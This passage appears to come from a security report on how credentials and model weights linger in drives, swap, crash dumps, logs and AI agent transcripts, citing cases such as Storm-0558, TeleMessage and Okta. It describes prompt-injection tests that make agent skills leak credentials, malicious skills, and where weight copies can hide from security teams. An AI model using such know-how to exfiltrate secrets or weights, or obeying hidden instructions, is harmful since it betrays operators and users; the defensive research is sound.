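Wiping single files was much less effective. The researchers tried methods from government standards and commercial software, most of them several times, and every method left data behind on the solid-state drives. Each method's worst run left between about 4% and 76% of a file, although some runs left as little as 0.01%. These are minimum figures, because the researchers tested several methods on each drive and a later one could have overwritten what an earlier one missed. Overwriting the drive's free space 100 times still left between 79% and 87% of the deleted data on the solid-state drive they tested.

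Wei and colleagues proposed that the drive should blank the old page whenever it writes a new version. In simulations, this added little overhead on flash that stores one bit per cell. On flash that stores more bits per cell, blanking a page can damage data nearby, and the overhead was sometimes high. A drive's owner can't add this feature, so the manufacturer has to provide it.

The failure rates come from a dozen drives made before 2011 and don't apply to the drives in today's AI servers, which mostly use a newer interface with different erase commands. But file wiping still fails because flash can't be overwritten in place.

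### Erasing a drive by destroying its key

The NIST guidelines by Chandramouli and Hibbard sort erasure methods into three levels. Clearing replaces the data everywhere a user can normally write and protects against simple recovery attempts. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory but may leave the drive usable. Destroying gives the same protection as purging but leaves the drive unable to store data again.

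NIST's July 2025 draft, which the final version replaced that September, advises against overwriting a drive many times with set patterns because this adds very little protection. It also warns that a user may be unable to overwrite all the old data on flash. Built-in erase commands can reach more of the drive, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly, and the tests by Wei and colleagues showed that manufacturers don't always do so. The final version adds guidance on establishing trust in vendors' implementations and, according to NIST's announcement, leaves most technical details to other standards, such as IEEE 2883.

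Cryptographic erase takes a different approach. If a drive has encrypted everything since its first use, destroying the key makes all the data unreadable in a fraction of a second, including old copies that the computer can't reach. The draft sets conditions for relying on this:

- Encryption must have been on before any sensitive data reached the drive. Otherwise unencrypted copies may remain.
- Every copy of the key has to go, including copies in backups or with a third party.
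- Keys that software manages need particular care, because the software may have stored them in ordinary files.

For cloud storage, cryptographic erase may be the only practical way to purge data, because customers can't access the physical drives. A data centre can also use it to erase one customer's data from a shared drive, if the drive uses separate keys for different areas. However, Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing the whole drive where possible.

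The main drawback of cryptographic erase is that it is hard to verify. Wei and colleagues pointed out that taking a drive apart can't prove that the drive destroyed its key, and thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that manufacturers would implement this step correctly. They favoured destroying the key and then erasing every block, after which someone can inspect the chips. This seems worth the extra time for model weights, since a surviving key would keep an old checkpoint readable for as long as the drive holds the data.

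### Swap, cached checkpoints and saved jobs on AI servers

Many AI companies run their jobs with Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes' *Swap memory management* page, updated in June 2026, describes fairly cautious defaults. The part of Kubernetes that runs on each Linux machine refuses to start if swap is on. An administrator can override this, but the jobs that Kubernetes manages still use no swap unless the administrator also allows it. However, system services outside those jobs can use swap, and some of them handle credentials.

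*KEP-2400*, the proposal to add swap support to Kubernetes, explains that swap was originally left out because it makes it difficult to account for memory use and to guarantee memory to a job. Leftover secrets had little to do with that decision, so an administrator who turns swap on to save memory may not realise that this also changes where secrets can end up.

When Kubernetes lets jobs use swap, it gives each eligible job a share in proportion to its memory request. For example, a job that requests 32 GB on a machine with 256 GB of memory and 64 GB of available swap could use 8 GB of swap. That's far too little to hold a frontier model's weights but enough to hold tens of millions of access tokens.

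Kubernetes supplies credentials to jobs as files held in memory, and on Linux 6.3 or later it marks those files so that they never go to swap. On older systems without this feature, it logs a warning and continues without the protection. Marking the file doesn't protect the copy a program makes when it reads a token. That copy is in ordinary memory, which can go to swap if the job is allowed to use swap. The Kubernetes project strongly encourages administrators to encrypt swap, but they have to set up the encryption themselves.

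Model weights are more likely to reach a disk through a local cache. Reading a checkpoint of hundreds of gigabytes over a network is slow, so operators often keep a copy on a fast solid-state drive in the server. Anyone with the right file permissions, including an agent running under the same account, can read these copies, or training backups like ByteDance's, while they are in use. Drive encryption doesn't prevent this, because the system decrypts the files for any program that has permission to open them.

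Deleted data can stay in a drive's flash chips. Suppose a drive is sold as 4 TB but has 10% more physical storage. Even after someone has overwritten every location the computer can reach, up to 400 GB of old data could in principle remain, about half the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's checkpoint. The actual amount would depend on how the drive manages its spare space. The experiments by Wei and colleagues used small drives and test patterns, so they don't show how much of a cached checkpoint would remain. Encrypting the cache from the start and destroying the key when the job ends would make any remaining copies unreadable, however many there are.

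Saving a running GPU job to disk can create another copy of the model's weights. Nvidia's tool for suspending GPU programs copies the contents of GPU memory into main memory, and a separate Linux tool can then write the whole program to disk. If the program was serving a model, the saved files may include the weights, prompts and any credentials that were in memory. These files don't look like model checkpoints, so a security team that searches only for checkpoints could miss them. Operators can apply the same encryption, access rules and deletion dates to these files as to model checkpoints.

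## Crash dumps and heap dumps

Engineers make dumps to read them, whereas people rarely open swap files or snapshots, which also put memory contents on disk. A crash dump holds some or all of a program's memory at the moment it failed. A heap dump holds a running program's working data, and an engineer usually requests one to find out why the program is using so much memory.

### What a dump contains

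A full crash dump, or core dump, contains the program's memory and the state of the processor. It includes any password or key the program was using, along with leftover copies in freed blocks. A reduced dump, or minidump, mainly contains the stack and leaves out the heap, which holds most of a program's data. *Desensitization*, a 2020 study by Ding, Hu and colleagues on removing private data from crash reports, states that Linux makes core dumps by default, while Windows and many large programs make minidumps. The study's averages for Firefox imply about 45 MB of non-zero data in a core dump and about 12 KB in a minidump.

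Even 12 KB can include secrets. Firefox keeps short pieces of text, up to about 64 characters, directly on the stack because this is faster. Ding and colleagues deliberately crashed the browser while it was handling cookies, submitting forms and suggesting earlier form entries. The minidumps contained cookies and form data, which on some websites included usernames, passwords and credit card details. Because the researchers chose where the browser would crash, their results show that minidumps can contain such data, but not how often real ones do.

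A crash report usually adds other information to the dump, such as the program's version, its open files and the drivers on the machine (Broadwell, Harren and Sastry, *Scrash*, 2003). Browsers may also add the address of the page the user was visiting and a comment from the user.

### From a protected machine to a vendor

A dump often starts on a machine that few people can use and ends up somewhere that many can:

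1. The machine writes the dump to its own disk. On many Linux systems, only an administrator can open it by default, according to the security company Qualys (2025). Older systems were less careful. The Windows tool Dr. Watson kept detailed reports in a directory that every user of the machine could read.

2. An engineer or an automatic process copies the dump to a debugging system, which has the source code and tools for analysing it. In Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company describes a production environment where staff need dedicated accounts and can't use email or browse the web. Its debugging system was on the corporate network, which allowed both.

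3. If another company wrote the program, the report may go to that company. Satvat (2018), in *Crashing Privacy*, describes how browsers do this. The browser asks the user for permission and sends the report to servers that sort crashes into groups, and these servers present the results to developers and sometimes to the public.

4. The vendor stores the report with those of its other users. Broadwell and colleagues point out that such a collection is an attractive target, and that keeping data safe for years takes different skills from writing good software.

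Each step adds a copy, and the earlier copies remain until someone deletes them. People who can read the new copy may not have permission to use the machine it came from.

### The Storm-0558 signing key

The best-known case of a secret that may have leaked through a crash dump is the breach of Microsoft Exchange Online in May and June 2023. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

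The group had a Microsoft signing key created in 2016. A service uses such a key to mark login tokens as genuine, so anyone with the key can forge a token for any account that relies on it. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use forged tokens to access business and government email too.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it said the most probable explanation was a crash dump from 2021, and described the safeguards that had failed. It corrected several parts of this account in March 2024.

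| September 2023 account | March 2024 update |
|---|---|
| A system that signs tokens for consumer accounts crashed in April 2021 and left a dump. | No change to this step |
| Microsoft's software removes secrets from dumps, but a race condition (an error that depends on timing) let the key through. | The race condition affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it. |
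| Microsoft's systems didn't notice the key in the dump. | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key. |
| The dump moved to a debugging system on the corporate network, in line with standard practice. | The rules didn't prohibit such a move at the time, so it could have happened. |
| Credential scanning missed the key there too. | The investigation has found limitations in credential scanning. |
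| Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging system. | The leading hypothesis is still that the group reached the key through an engineer's account. |

*Microsoft's account of how the key leaked, with its later corrections.*

Microsoft had already said in September 2023 that it had no logs showing that the group took the dump, because it no longer kept logs from that time. The correction about the race condition removed another part of the explanation. If the race condition didn't put the key in the dump, the updated account gives no reason why the software would have failed to remove the key.

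The Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence that the key was ever in a crash dump or that anyone stole it from one. According to the Board, Microsoft realised soon after the September announcement that it lacked this evidence, and came to consider the dump theory no more likely than the others. It told the Board this in November 2023 but didn't correct its public account until March 2024, after repeated questions. The Board disagreed with Microsoft's description of the errors as "not material", because customers who thought the cause was known couldn't judge their own risk properly.

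In its March update, Microsoft still favours the explanation that key material left the secure environment by mistake and the group found it on a debugging system. This is hard to reconcile with what the Board reports, unless the key could have left in some form other than a crash dump.

To prove a theft from a dump, investigators would need to show that a dump contained the key, that this dump reached the debugging system, and that the group copied it. As of March 2024, Microsoft had shown only that its rules would have allowed a dump to be moved to that system. Microsoft had also only inferred the link between the 2021 break-in and the 2023 email theft, which it considered likely because it knew of no other intrusion by this group into its network. The missing dump doesn't rule the theory out, though, since someone could have deleted the file years before the investigation. The cause is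 unknown, so the case shouldn't count as a known theft from a crash dump.

Some of the Board's findings do not depend on how the group got the key. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. That year it stopped replacing consumer signing keys altogether, after manual replacement contributed to a major outage. If it had kept replacing them, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. Microsoft has since banned staff from taking such dump material out of the production environment, a sensible rule even if no dump caused this breach.

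### Secrets in browser crash reports

Satvat studied 2,493,278 crash reports from a major browser, which were collected over six years, published and later withdrawn. The publisher had removed some personal data, but keyword searches still found 21,298 session and token identifiers (about one per 117 reports) and 621 passwords (about one per 4,000). A website uses a session identifier to recognise a logged-in user, so a thief who obtains the identifier before it expires may be able to use the account.

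These secrets were in the web addresses and user comments that accompanied the crash data, not in the memory dumps. Some websites put passwords and session identifiers in page addresses, which the browser recorded when it crashed. In other cases, users typed a password into the comment box, hoping someone would log in and fix the problem. The figures show that removing the dump from a report may leave secrets in the rest of it, but they don't measure how often a memory dump contains a secret.

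The counts are also approximate. To protect the people concerned, Satvat relied on automated searches and didn't check the results by hand. The searches may have missed passwords without an obvious label, and nobody tested whether the session identifiers still worked.

As a remedy, Satvat wrote a short program that looks for words such as "password" or "token" and hides the next four characters before the report leaves the user's computer. In a test, it masked the sensitive data in all 500 addresses and 500 comments, but made 40 of the addresses less useful for debugging. Hiding four characters isn't enough, though. If a token uses only the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f, the hidden characters have 65,536 possible combinations, which may be few enough to guess. Hiding the whole value would be safer and would rarely hinder a developer.

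### TeleMessage's exposed heap dumps

Unlike in the Storm-0558 case, there is direct evidence that a hacker used credentials from a dump in the 2025 breach of TeleMessage. The company sells modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp and other messaging apps that archive messages for companies and US government agencies. In May 2025, anyone on the internet could obtain a heap dump from its archive server without logging in. The dumps contained usernames and passwords, which the hacker used to log in to TeleMessage's administration panel. The hacker told reporters that breaking in took 15 to 20 minutes (Lee and Cox, 2025, *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*).

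Two weeks later, the group Distributed Denial of Secrets released 410 GB of the dumps to journalists and researchers (Lee, 2025, *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server*). Lee, a member of the group, then analysed the 2,729 dumps, all from 4 May. They yielded 60,012 messages, 36,388 of them in readable text, and details of 44,503 senders and recipients (Lee, 2025, *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more*). Lee had previously found private cryptographic keys in the dumps.

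The totals are rough, because Lee warns that they still include some duplicates and the analysis skipped truncated message records. They average about 22 messages per dump, since each file captured only what was in the server's memory at one moment. The breach was serious because the server kept producing new dumps; a single misplaced file would have exposed far less.

Most of the messages dated from that month, but the oldest was from November 2022. The server may have loaded that message shortly before the dump, so its age doesn't mean it had been in memory for two and a half years.

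Better memory clearing would probably have made little difference, because the server was still using much of this data. The main failure was that outsiders could reach a debugging feature. NIST's *CVE-2025-48927* (2025), the official record of the flaw, classifies it as an insecure default setting. On 1 July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited.

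An AI company would face an equivalent risk if an internal service held credentials and had a similar debugging feature. Even if outsiders couldn't reach the service, every employee and agent on the internal network might be able to.

### Flaws in Linux crash handlers

Dumps can also leak on the machine that made them. In May 2025, Qualys disclosed flaws in two programs that save crash dumps on Linux: Apport, the standard on Ubuntu, and systemd-coredump, the standard on Fedora and on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10. The flaws let an ordinary user read the dump of a program that had been running with higher privileges. Qualys demonstrated this on a program that checks passwords, whose dump contained password hashes from the machine. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, so an attacker still has to guess the password and check the guess against the hash.

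Qualys and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, differed on how serious this was. Qualys emphasised that dumps might also contain encryption keys or customer data. Canonical pointed to a severity score of 4.7 out of 10. The attack was complex and required existing access to the machine, and Canonical thought a leak of hashed passwords had limited practical impact (Galland, 2025, *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*).

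Canonical's assessment seems fair for a server with a few trusted users. The need for local access offers less protection on a shared AI cluster, where many researchers and agents can run programs on the same machines. Strong passwords would remain safe after the demonstrated leak because attackers would still have to guess them, but attackers could use a token or key from a dump immediately.

Updates fixed both programs. The kernel developer Christian Brauner also added fixes to every stable series of the Linux kernel, according to *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list (van der Waa, 2025). For administrators who couldn't update at once, Qualys and Canonical described a setting that stops the system from making dumps of privileged programs. Canonical recommended it only as a last resort and advised reversing it after the update, because it also prevents engineers from investigating those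 programs' crashes.

### Removing secrets from dumps

Scrash, the system that Broadwell and colleagues built in 2003, separates sensitive data from the rest of a program's memory so that a cleaning tool can erase it from the dump. It works as follows:

1. The developer marks the variables that hold sensitive data. Alternatively, the developer can mark everything that certain functions return, such as those that read from the keyboard or network.
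2. An analysis tool works out where this data could go in the program and marks those variables too.
3. Scrash rewrites the program's source code so that all the marked variables are in a separate region of memory.
4. After a crash, the cleaning tool overwrites that region in the dump.

The researchers tested this on ssh, the remote-login program. The password appeared in a dump from the original version but not in a cleaned dump from the modified version. Copying a 100 MB file with a related program took 6% longer.

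How much Scrash hinders debugging depends on how much data it marks as sensitive. In ssh, it marked 59% of stack variables as possibly sensitive, and about 98% of the program's own requests for heap memory went to the sensitive region. Broadwell and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because the state of the connection matters more to a developer than the data passing through it. But in other programs, a bug may appear only with particular input, and a developer may need to see that input.

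Scrash also can't modify precompiled libraries, which may make their own copies of a secret. It doesn't hide clues in the rest of the dump, such as which branch of the code ran after a password check. And it cleans the dump only after the system has written the full version to disk, where a solid-state drive may retain that version even after it is overwritten. Broadwell and colleagues suggested building the cleaning into the operating system, so that only the clean version would be written.

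Ding and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their tool, Desensitization, keeps the data that developers commonly use to diagnose bugs and attacks and replaces everything else with zeros, so it doesn't have to recognise secrets. It mostly keeps pointers, which are values that give locations in memory, along with the heap's bookkeeping records and possible traces of an attack. Developers don't have to mark anything, and the tool works without a program's source code.

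In tests on 13,390 dumps from 86 known bugs and simulated attacks, the method removed an average of 80.9% of the non-zero bytes from core dumps and 49.0% from minidumps, in under 15 seconds per crash. Two crash-analysis services gave the reports they received the same labels before and after the removal, so developers could still see which crashes had the same cause.

These percentages don't measure privacy directly, because a tool that removes 80.9% of a dump can still leave a password in the remaining 19.1%. The results for text are more informative. In core dumps, the tool removed nearly all strings of nine or more readable characters. In Firefox minidumps, it removed an average of 154 bytes of such strings and left 52, some of which may have been pointers that happened to look like text. It also removed the cookies and form data that the researchers had found in the Firefox minidumps.

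The paper includes no test of whether developers could fix bugs as quickly with the reduced dumps. Grouping crashes needs much less information than explaining a wrong value, so the tool seems well suited to the many reports that a vendor only counts and sorts, but less suited to a rare failure that depends on the data itself.

### Excluding memory and turning dumps off

A Linux program can mark a region of its memory so that the kernel leaves it out of core dumps. This suits a small store of keys, because engineers still get the rest of the program's memory in the dump. As with memory locking, it doesn't protect copies that the program makes elsewhere. The marking also doesn't apply to Java heap dumps like TeleMessage's, because the Java runtime writes those, not the kernel.

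An administrator can instead exclude whole categories of memory from a dump, such as memory that several programs share, without changing the programs. However, the excluded memory may contain the cause of the crash, and the memory that remains may still contain secrets.

Turning dumps off prevents the copy of memory from being made, but an engineer then has to diagnose the failure from other records, such as text logs, or reproduce it. Reproducing it may be difficult if it first occurred after several days on thousands of machines. An operator can keep stack traces, like those that ByteDance's training system uses, without keeping full dumps. A basic trace contains function names and code locations rather than the contents of memory, so it is much less likely to include a secret.

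Turning dumps off seems reasonable for a service that signs tokens or stores credentials, because a leaked key could do far more damage than a slow diagnosis. For most other programs, a minidump with the secrets removed is a better compromise. Developers may not need many full dumps. Satvat cites estimates that about 90% of browser crash reports are duplicates that nobody processes further. A vendor could collect a short trace for every crash and ask for a full dump only when the trace is new.

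### Dumps of accelerator memory

Dumps from an accelerator can include its memory. Nvidia's documentation for CUDA-GDB, its debugger for GPU programs, describes a core dump that can be created when a program fails on the GPU. This feature is off by default. When enabled, the standard version saves the GPU's memory, including the main area that holds a model's weights. A lightweight version omits the memory contents.

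A Linux core dump normally doesn't include GPU memory, but it can include weights that a program copied from a checkpoint file into main memory before sending them to the GPU. If the program instead mapped the file, which lets it read the file as though it were already in memory, Linux's default settings leave the unmodified contents out of the dump.

If DeepSeek-V4-Pro were split across four GPUs, a full dump from one of them would be at least 217 GB and contain one shard of the model. Getting a whole model would usually require dumps from several GPUs. Files this large are slow to write and easy to notice, but like saved GPU jobs, they don't look like checkpoints.

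A lightweight crash dump is often enough to find the function that failed. It helps less when the problem is a wrong value in memory, because the engineer needs to see that value. If the same fault occurs with random values in place of the real weights, the engineer can take a full dump that doesn't contain the real weights.

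## Logs, telemetry and agent transcripts

Logs and telemetry (operating data that software sends to a central store or a vendor) are much smaller than memory dumps and easier to search, so more people read them. A secret in a log is also easier to find because it's already in plain text.

### How secrets get into text records

As in the earlier example of a failed download, a token can end up in an error message or the command history. Most of the other routes are also ordinary debugging habits:

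- **Program listings.** An engineer who lists the programs running on a machine may also see the commands that started them, including any passwords typed there.
- **Environment listings.** Programs often receive keys through environment variables, which are named settings that a program gets when it starts. An engineer who prints all of them to check one setting prints the keys too.
- **Captured web traffic.** A browser can record everything it exchanges with a website, including whatever proves that the user is logged in.
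- **Debug output.** A developer prints a value to check it and forgets to remove the line before releasing the program.

Monitoring code generated by AI coding tools may log whole requests and responses, including tokens and cookies, according to a survey of the risks of AI-written software (Jha, Anand and colleagues, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, 2026).

### The Okta support breach

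Okta runs login systems that other companies' employees use to reach their applications. When a customer reports a problem, Okta's support staff often ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a recording of browser traffic that helps them reproduce the fault (Bradbury, 2023, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*). The University of Alaska's *Generate a HAR file for Troubleshooting* warns that these files can contain authorisation tokens, cookies and passwords typed into forms.

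Session tokens, which browsers often store in cookies, mattered most in this case. Like the session identifiers in Satvat's crash reports, they let a website recognise a logged-in user, so a thief with a valid token often doesn't need the password.

Okta's *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that an intruder had access to support files from 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October 2023. The intruder used session tokens from some of the files to take over sessions at five of those customers. The intruder got in with a service account (an account meant for software) that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's password was saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got the password by compromising the employee's personal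 Google account or personal device.

One of the five customers was BeyondTrust (2023), a security company. On 2 October, one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file at the request of Okta's support staff. Within 30 minutes, the intruder was using the session cookie from the file, with mixed results:

- The web console for administrators refused access, because BeyondTrust had added a rule that only company-managed devices could open it.
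- The main dashboard asked for further verification, which the intruder couldn't provide.
- Okta's programming interface, which other software uses to send commands, accepted the cookie. The intruder used it to create an account with a name like those of BeyondTrust's real service accounts.

BeyondTrust's monitoring raised an alert, and the company disabled the new account before anyone used it. The administrator's strong login method did not help because the stolen session was already logged in.

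Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, discovered a similar attack on 18 October. According to *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), the intruder had apparently taken a session token from an employee's support ticket and compromised two employee accounts. Cloudflare contained the attack before it reached customer data.

Cloudflare then tried to replace all the credentials exposed through the Okta breach, but missed four out of thousands because staff wrongly believed they were unused. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas describe in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* how an intruder used those four in November to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code, and searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token". They don't say whether the four credentials came from HAR files. Afterwards, Cloudflare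 replaced more than 5,000 credentials and deleted every HAR file on the wiki in case it contained a token.

Cloudflare's *Introducing HAR Sanitizer* describes a tool that removes session cookies and a common type of token from a HAR file on the user's own computer, before the file is shared. Okta cleans files when customers upload them, replacing most cookies with the start of a hash of the original value and removing the signatures from security tokens. A service should reject a token without its signature, but support staff can still read the rest. Okta warns that its automatic cleaning may miss some items.

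These tools help only if people use them. Cloudflare (2026) has since added a control that lets a company block uploads of uncleaned HAR files or redirect the user to the cleaning tool.

### Why agents spread secrets further

In an ordinary terminal, a program that prints a token shows it to one person. An agent's software handles the same output differently:

1. The model requests a tool, such as a command, and the agent's software runs it.
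2. The software captures what the tool prints and adds it to the conversation.
3. It sends the conversation back to the model, often on another company's servers, so that the model can choose the next step.
4. It stores the conversation as an agent transcript.

Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the task is finished. A token printed near the start can therefore go to the model again in every later round, and the model may copy it into its own messages and commands.

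*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) points out that a model provider may keep or cache this text even if it doesn't train on it. Telemetry can create further copies. According to *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), tracing tools for AI applications record prompts and model calls, usually in the cloud.

### Printed credentials in agent skills

An agent skill is a package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a new task, such as managing a calendar. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how skills expose credentials. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed in February 2026 on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace.

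The researchers began with keyword searches and an analysis of each skill's text and code, which left 3,156 skills to test. They ran each skill in an isolated environment with an AI agent and fake credentials. Each credential contained a unique marker so that they could trace where it went. They tested each skill three times with normal requests and three times with hostile instructions hidden in content that the skill read. The tests flagged 1,427 skills, and three reviewers compared what each one did with what its description promised.

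The reviewers confirmed problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 exposed credentials by accident. The accidental group had 1,371 separate issues:

| How the skill exposed credentials | Issues | Share | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console logs, debug output and responses from other services | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Credentials written into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
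| Credentials passed in command lines or web addresses | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Command histories, temporary files and similar remnants | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

*Accidental issues found by Chen and colleagues. A skill can appear in more than one row.*

The widely quoted 73.5% is a share of the accidental issues. As a share of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills, it would be 59%. One skill printed both a Google access token and the refresh token used to get new ones. A developer testing that code outside an agent might see no harm in it, but when an agent runs it, both tokens go into the model's input.

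These figures count opportunities for a leak, not thefts. Of the 437 accidental cases, 237 exposed a credential in at most one of the three normal runs, but exposed one when given hostile instructions to do so. This is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that 89.6% of all affected skills leak credentials during normal execution. The sample came from a single marketplace, and the code analysis fully covered only Python and JavaScript.

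Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from tool output before it reaches the model. This would protect users even when a skill's developer has left a debugging line in the code.

### Five tokens repeated across a developer's sessions

Khan and Kumar K S examined transcripts from 45 sessions in which one of them had used a coding agent for real work between April and October 2026. They searched the 102,233 records for common token formats, private keys and text that appeared to set a password.

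Sixteen of the 45 sessions contained credential-like strings, spread over 1,326 records. The agent wrote about 97% of these records (654 messages and 628 instructions to tools), and the other 44 were prompts from the developer.

The search was broad, so some matches may have been harmless, such as an example password. The more reliable figure is 208 matches for well-known token formats. These came from five different tokens, each appearing about 42 times on average. Deleting the first message that contained a token would have left nearly all of its copies in place.

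Khan and Kumar K S also built a ledger that records the agents' actions. Their software filters the data before storing any of it. The ledger contained no credential-like strings and took up a fifth of the space of the original transcripts. Each entry includes a code calculated from the one before, so later tampering can be detected.

The ledger leaves out all prompts, messages, commands and tool output, and keeps facts such as which tool ran and whether it succeeded. The result therefore shows that such a record can be free of secrets, but not that a filter could reliably clean a full transcript. The study covers only one developer and one agent product, so the share of sessions with secrets may be quite different elsewhere.

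### Secrets that pattern scanners miss

Most software for redacting secrets looks for familiar patterns, such as the opening characters of a company's keys or the words "API key" followed by a value. While auditing agent logs, Xia and Park found a key that such software could easily miss. An agent had listed the programs running on a machine, and one program's command line contained the key as a fallback for a missing setting. The key was in the middle of a longer expression, in output that nobody had expected to contain a secret.

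Their system, SlotGuard, runs on the user's side and replaces sensitive values before the conversation goes to the model's provider:

1. It searches prompts, tool output and file contents for secrets and for private details such as names in file paths.
2. It replaces each secret with an invented value in the same format. For file paths, it substitutes labels but keeps useful parts such as the file type.
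3. It stores the real and invented values in a local table and looks for later mentions of the same secret, including fragments.
4. When the model asks a tool to use the invented value, SlotGuard passes the real one to the tool without adding it to the conversation.

The format matters because agents need to write working commands. If a label such as "API_KEY" replaces the secret, the model may conclude that the key is missing or write a command that fails. Xia and Park tested several methods on artificial transcripts and tasks:

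| Method | Planted credentials exposed | Tasks completed, across four models |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 93.5–100% |
| Generic labels | Not reported | 2.5% |
| Placeholders naming the type of secret | 23.5% | 20.5–38.5% |
| SlotGuard | 0% | 89.5–100% |

*The exposure test used 852 planted credentials and the task test used 200 tasks.*

The 23.5% matches the 200 credentials that the researchers planted in pieces. Replacing credentials with invented values alone left the same share exposed, so linking the pieces reduced it to zero. The invented values mainly helped the agent keep working. The basic replacement step took about 14 microseconds per turn, so speed is not an obstacle.

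SlotGuard could still miss real secrets despite its score of zero on planted ones. The researchers didn't test it on transcripts from live deployments, compare it with commercial scanners, or have an attacker try to reconstruct the hidden values. SlotGuard also has to keep the real values in a local table, which needs protection for as long as it exists.

### Facts that remain in an agent's memory

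Some agents have a long-term memory, a store of past messages or summaries that they can search in later sessions. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting a private fact from such a store really removes it. They invented 456 facts and placed them in long fictional conversations. For each fact, one or more messages stated it outright, and about eight others supported it without stating it.

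In one example, a user wants the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages mention the contract, the firm's owner, the owner's husband and his job. A reader could work out the secret by combining these messages, even though none of them reveals it alone.

The researchers deleted the messages that stated each fact, along with any summaries based on them. They then asked about the fact in two ways, using five memory designs and four models:

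- When the model relied on the memory system's own search, it answered correctly in 17% to 77% of cases, depending on the design and model.
- When the researchers gave the same model all the surviving evidence, it answered correctly in 85% to 99% of cases.

Next, for each fact, a model chose ten more messages to delete from the 20 that the system's search had found. Given the remaining evidence, the model could still work out 39% to 76% of the facts. The main problem was the search, which found only about half of the relevant messages. In tests on some of the facts, widening the search from 20 messages to 60 reduced the share the model could work out by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points, with the same number of deletions.

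These were personal and business facts, so the percentages don't apply to passwords or keys. Nobody can work out a random token from messages about a related contract, for example. A token survives only if a copy or enough fragments of it remain. But an assistant's failure to repeat a token is weak evidence that the memory no longer contains it, because the system's search may have missed it, so revoking the token is safer than relying on deletion.

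### Why investigators want detailed records

Organisations could avoid many of these problems by recording less, but they would then know less about what agents and intruders had done. Khan and Kumar K S list four things that an overseer should be able to establish. Three of them are reasons to record more: which agent made a change and on whose instruction, what evidence shows that the change works, and whether the record is complete. The fourth, whether sensitive data got into the record, is a reason to record less.

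Agents' own reports are not enough for this. Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in the 45 sessions in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. They identified checks with an automatic classifier, which at one point misclassified copying a script to another machine as running it. One of them noticed the error only by reading the original sequence of tool calls, which the ledger doesn't keep.

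The Okta investigation also depended on details of the logs. For 14 days, Okta's staff missed the intruder's downloads because they were checking the log events for files opened from within a support case. The intruder had used a separate file list, which created a different type of event. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta a suspicious IP address, which led investigators to the service account three days later. The logs were also missing the intruder's final hours. Once Okta had the full logs, it found more stolen files and revoked the session tokens in them.

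The logs that helped Okta recorded who had opened which file and from where. They did not need to contain the session tokens, which were in the HAR files. In a case like this, an organisation can keep detailed access logs and still remove secrets from the files. In agent transcripts, secrets are harder to separate from the record of actions, because the command that shows what an agent did may also contain the password it used.

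### Redaction, restricted access and short retention

Redacting data before storing it gives the strongest protection, but investigators can't recover what the software removed. If an agent used a credential without permission, a record marked only "redacted" doesn't show which credential it used.

A better method is to replace each secret with a code calculated from it using a separate key. The same secret always gets the same code, so investigators can follow it through the records without seeing it. If they later learn that a token leaked, they can calculate its code and search for every use. SlotGuard's replacements last for only one session, which is better for privacy but makes it harder to trace a token across sessions.

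Redaction also fails when the software doesn't recognise a secret. Scanning stored files can catch some of the secrets it missed, but Jha and colleagues note that an agent may leak a secret through temporary output that isn't stored in a scannable form. A live monitor could check the original text before redaction, but if the monitor is an AI model, its input may go into another transcript that also needs redacting.

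Restricting access keeps the full record for investigators but stops most colleagues and agents from reading it. It does little against an intruder who takes over an account with the right permissions, as happened at Okta. It can also slow an investigation, especially when the people who notice the problem work for another company. BeyondTrust asked Okta for more logs on 11 October, received them two days later, found discrepancies and had to ask again.

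Short retention limits how many old secrets an intruder can find, but it would have done little to protect BeyondTrust, because an attacker was using its session cookie within 30 minutes of the upload. Short retention can also destroy evidence. If Okta had deleted its access logs after 14 days, the records of the first four days of the intrusion would have been gone when investigators identified the service account on 16 October.

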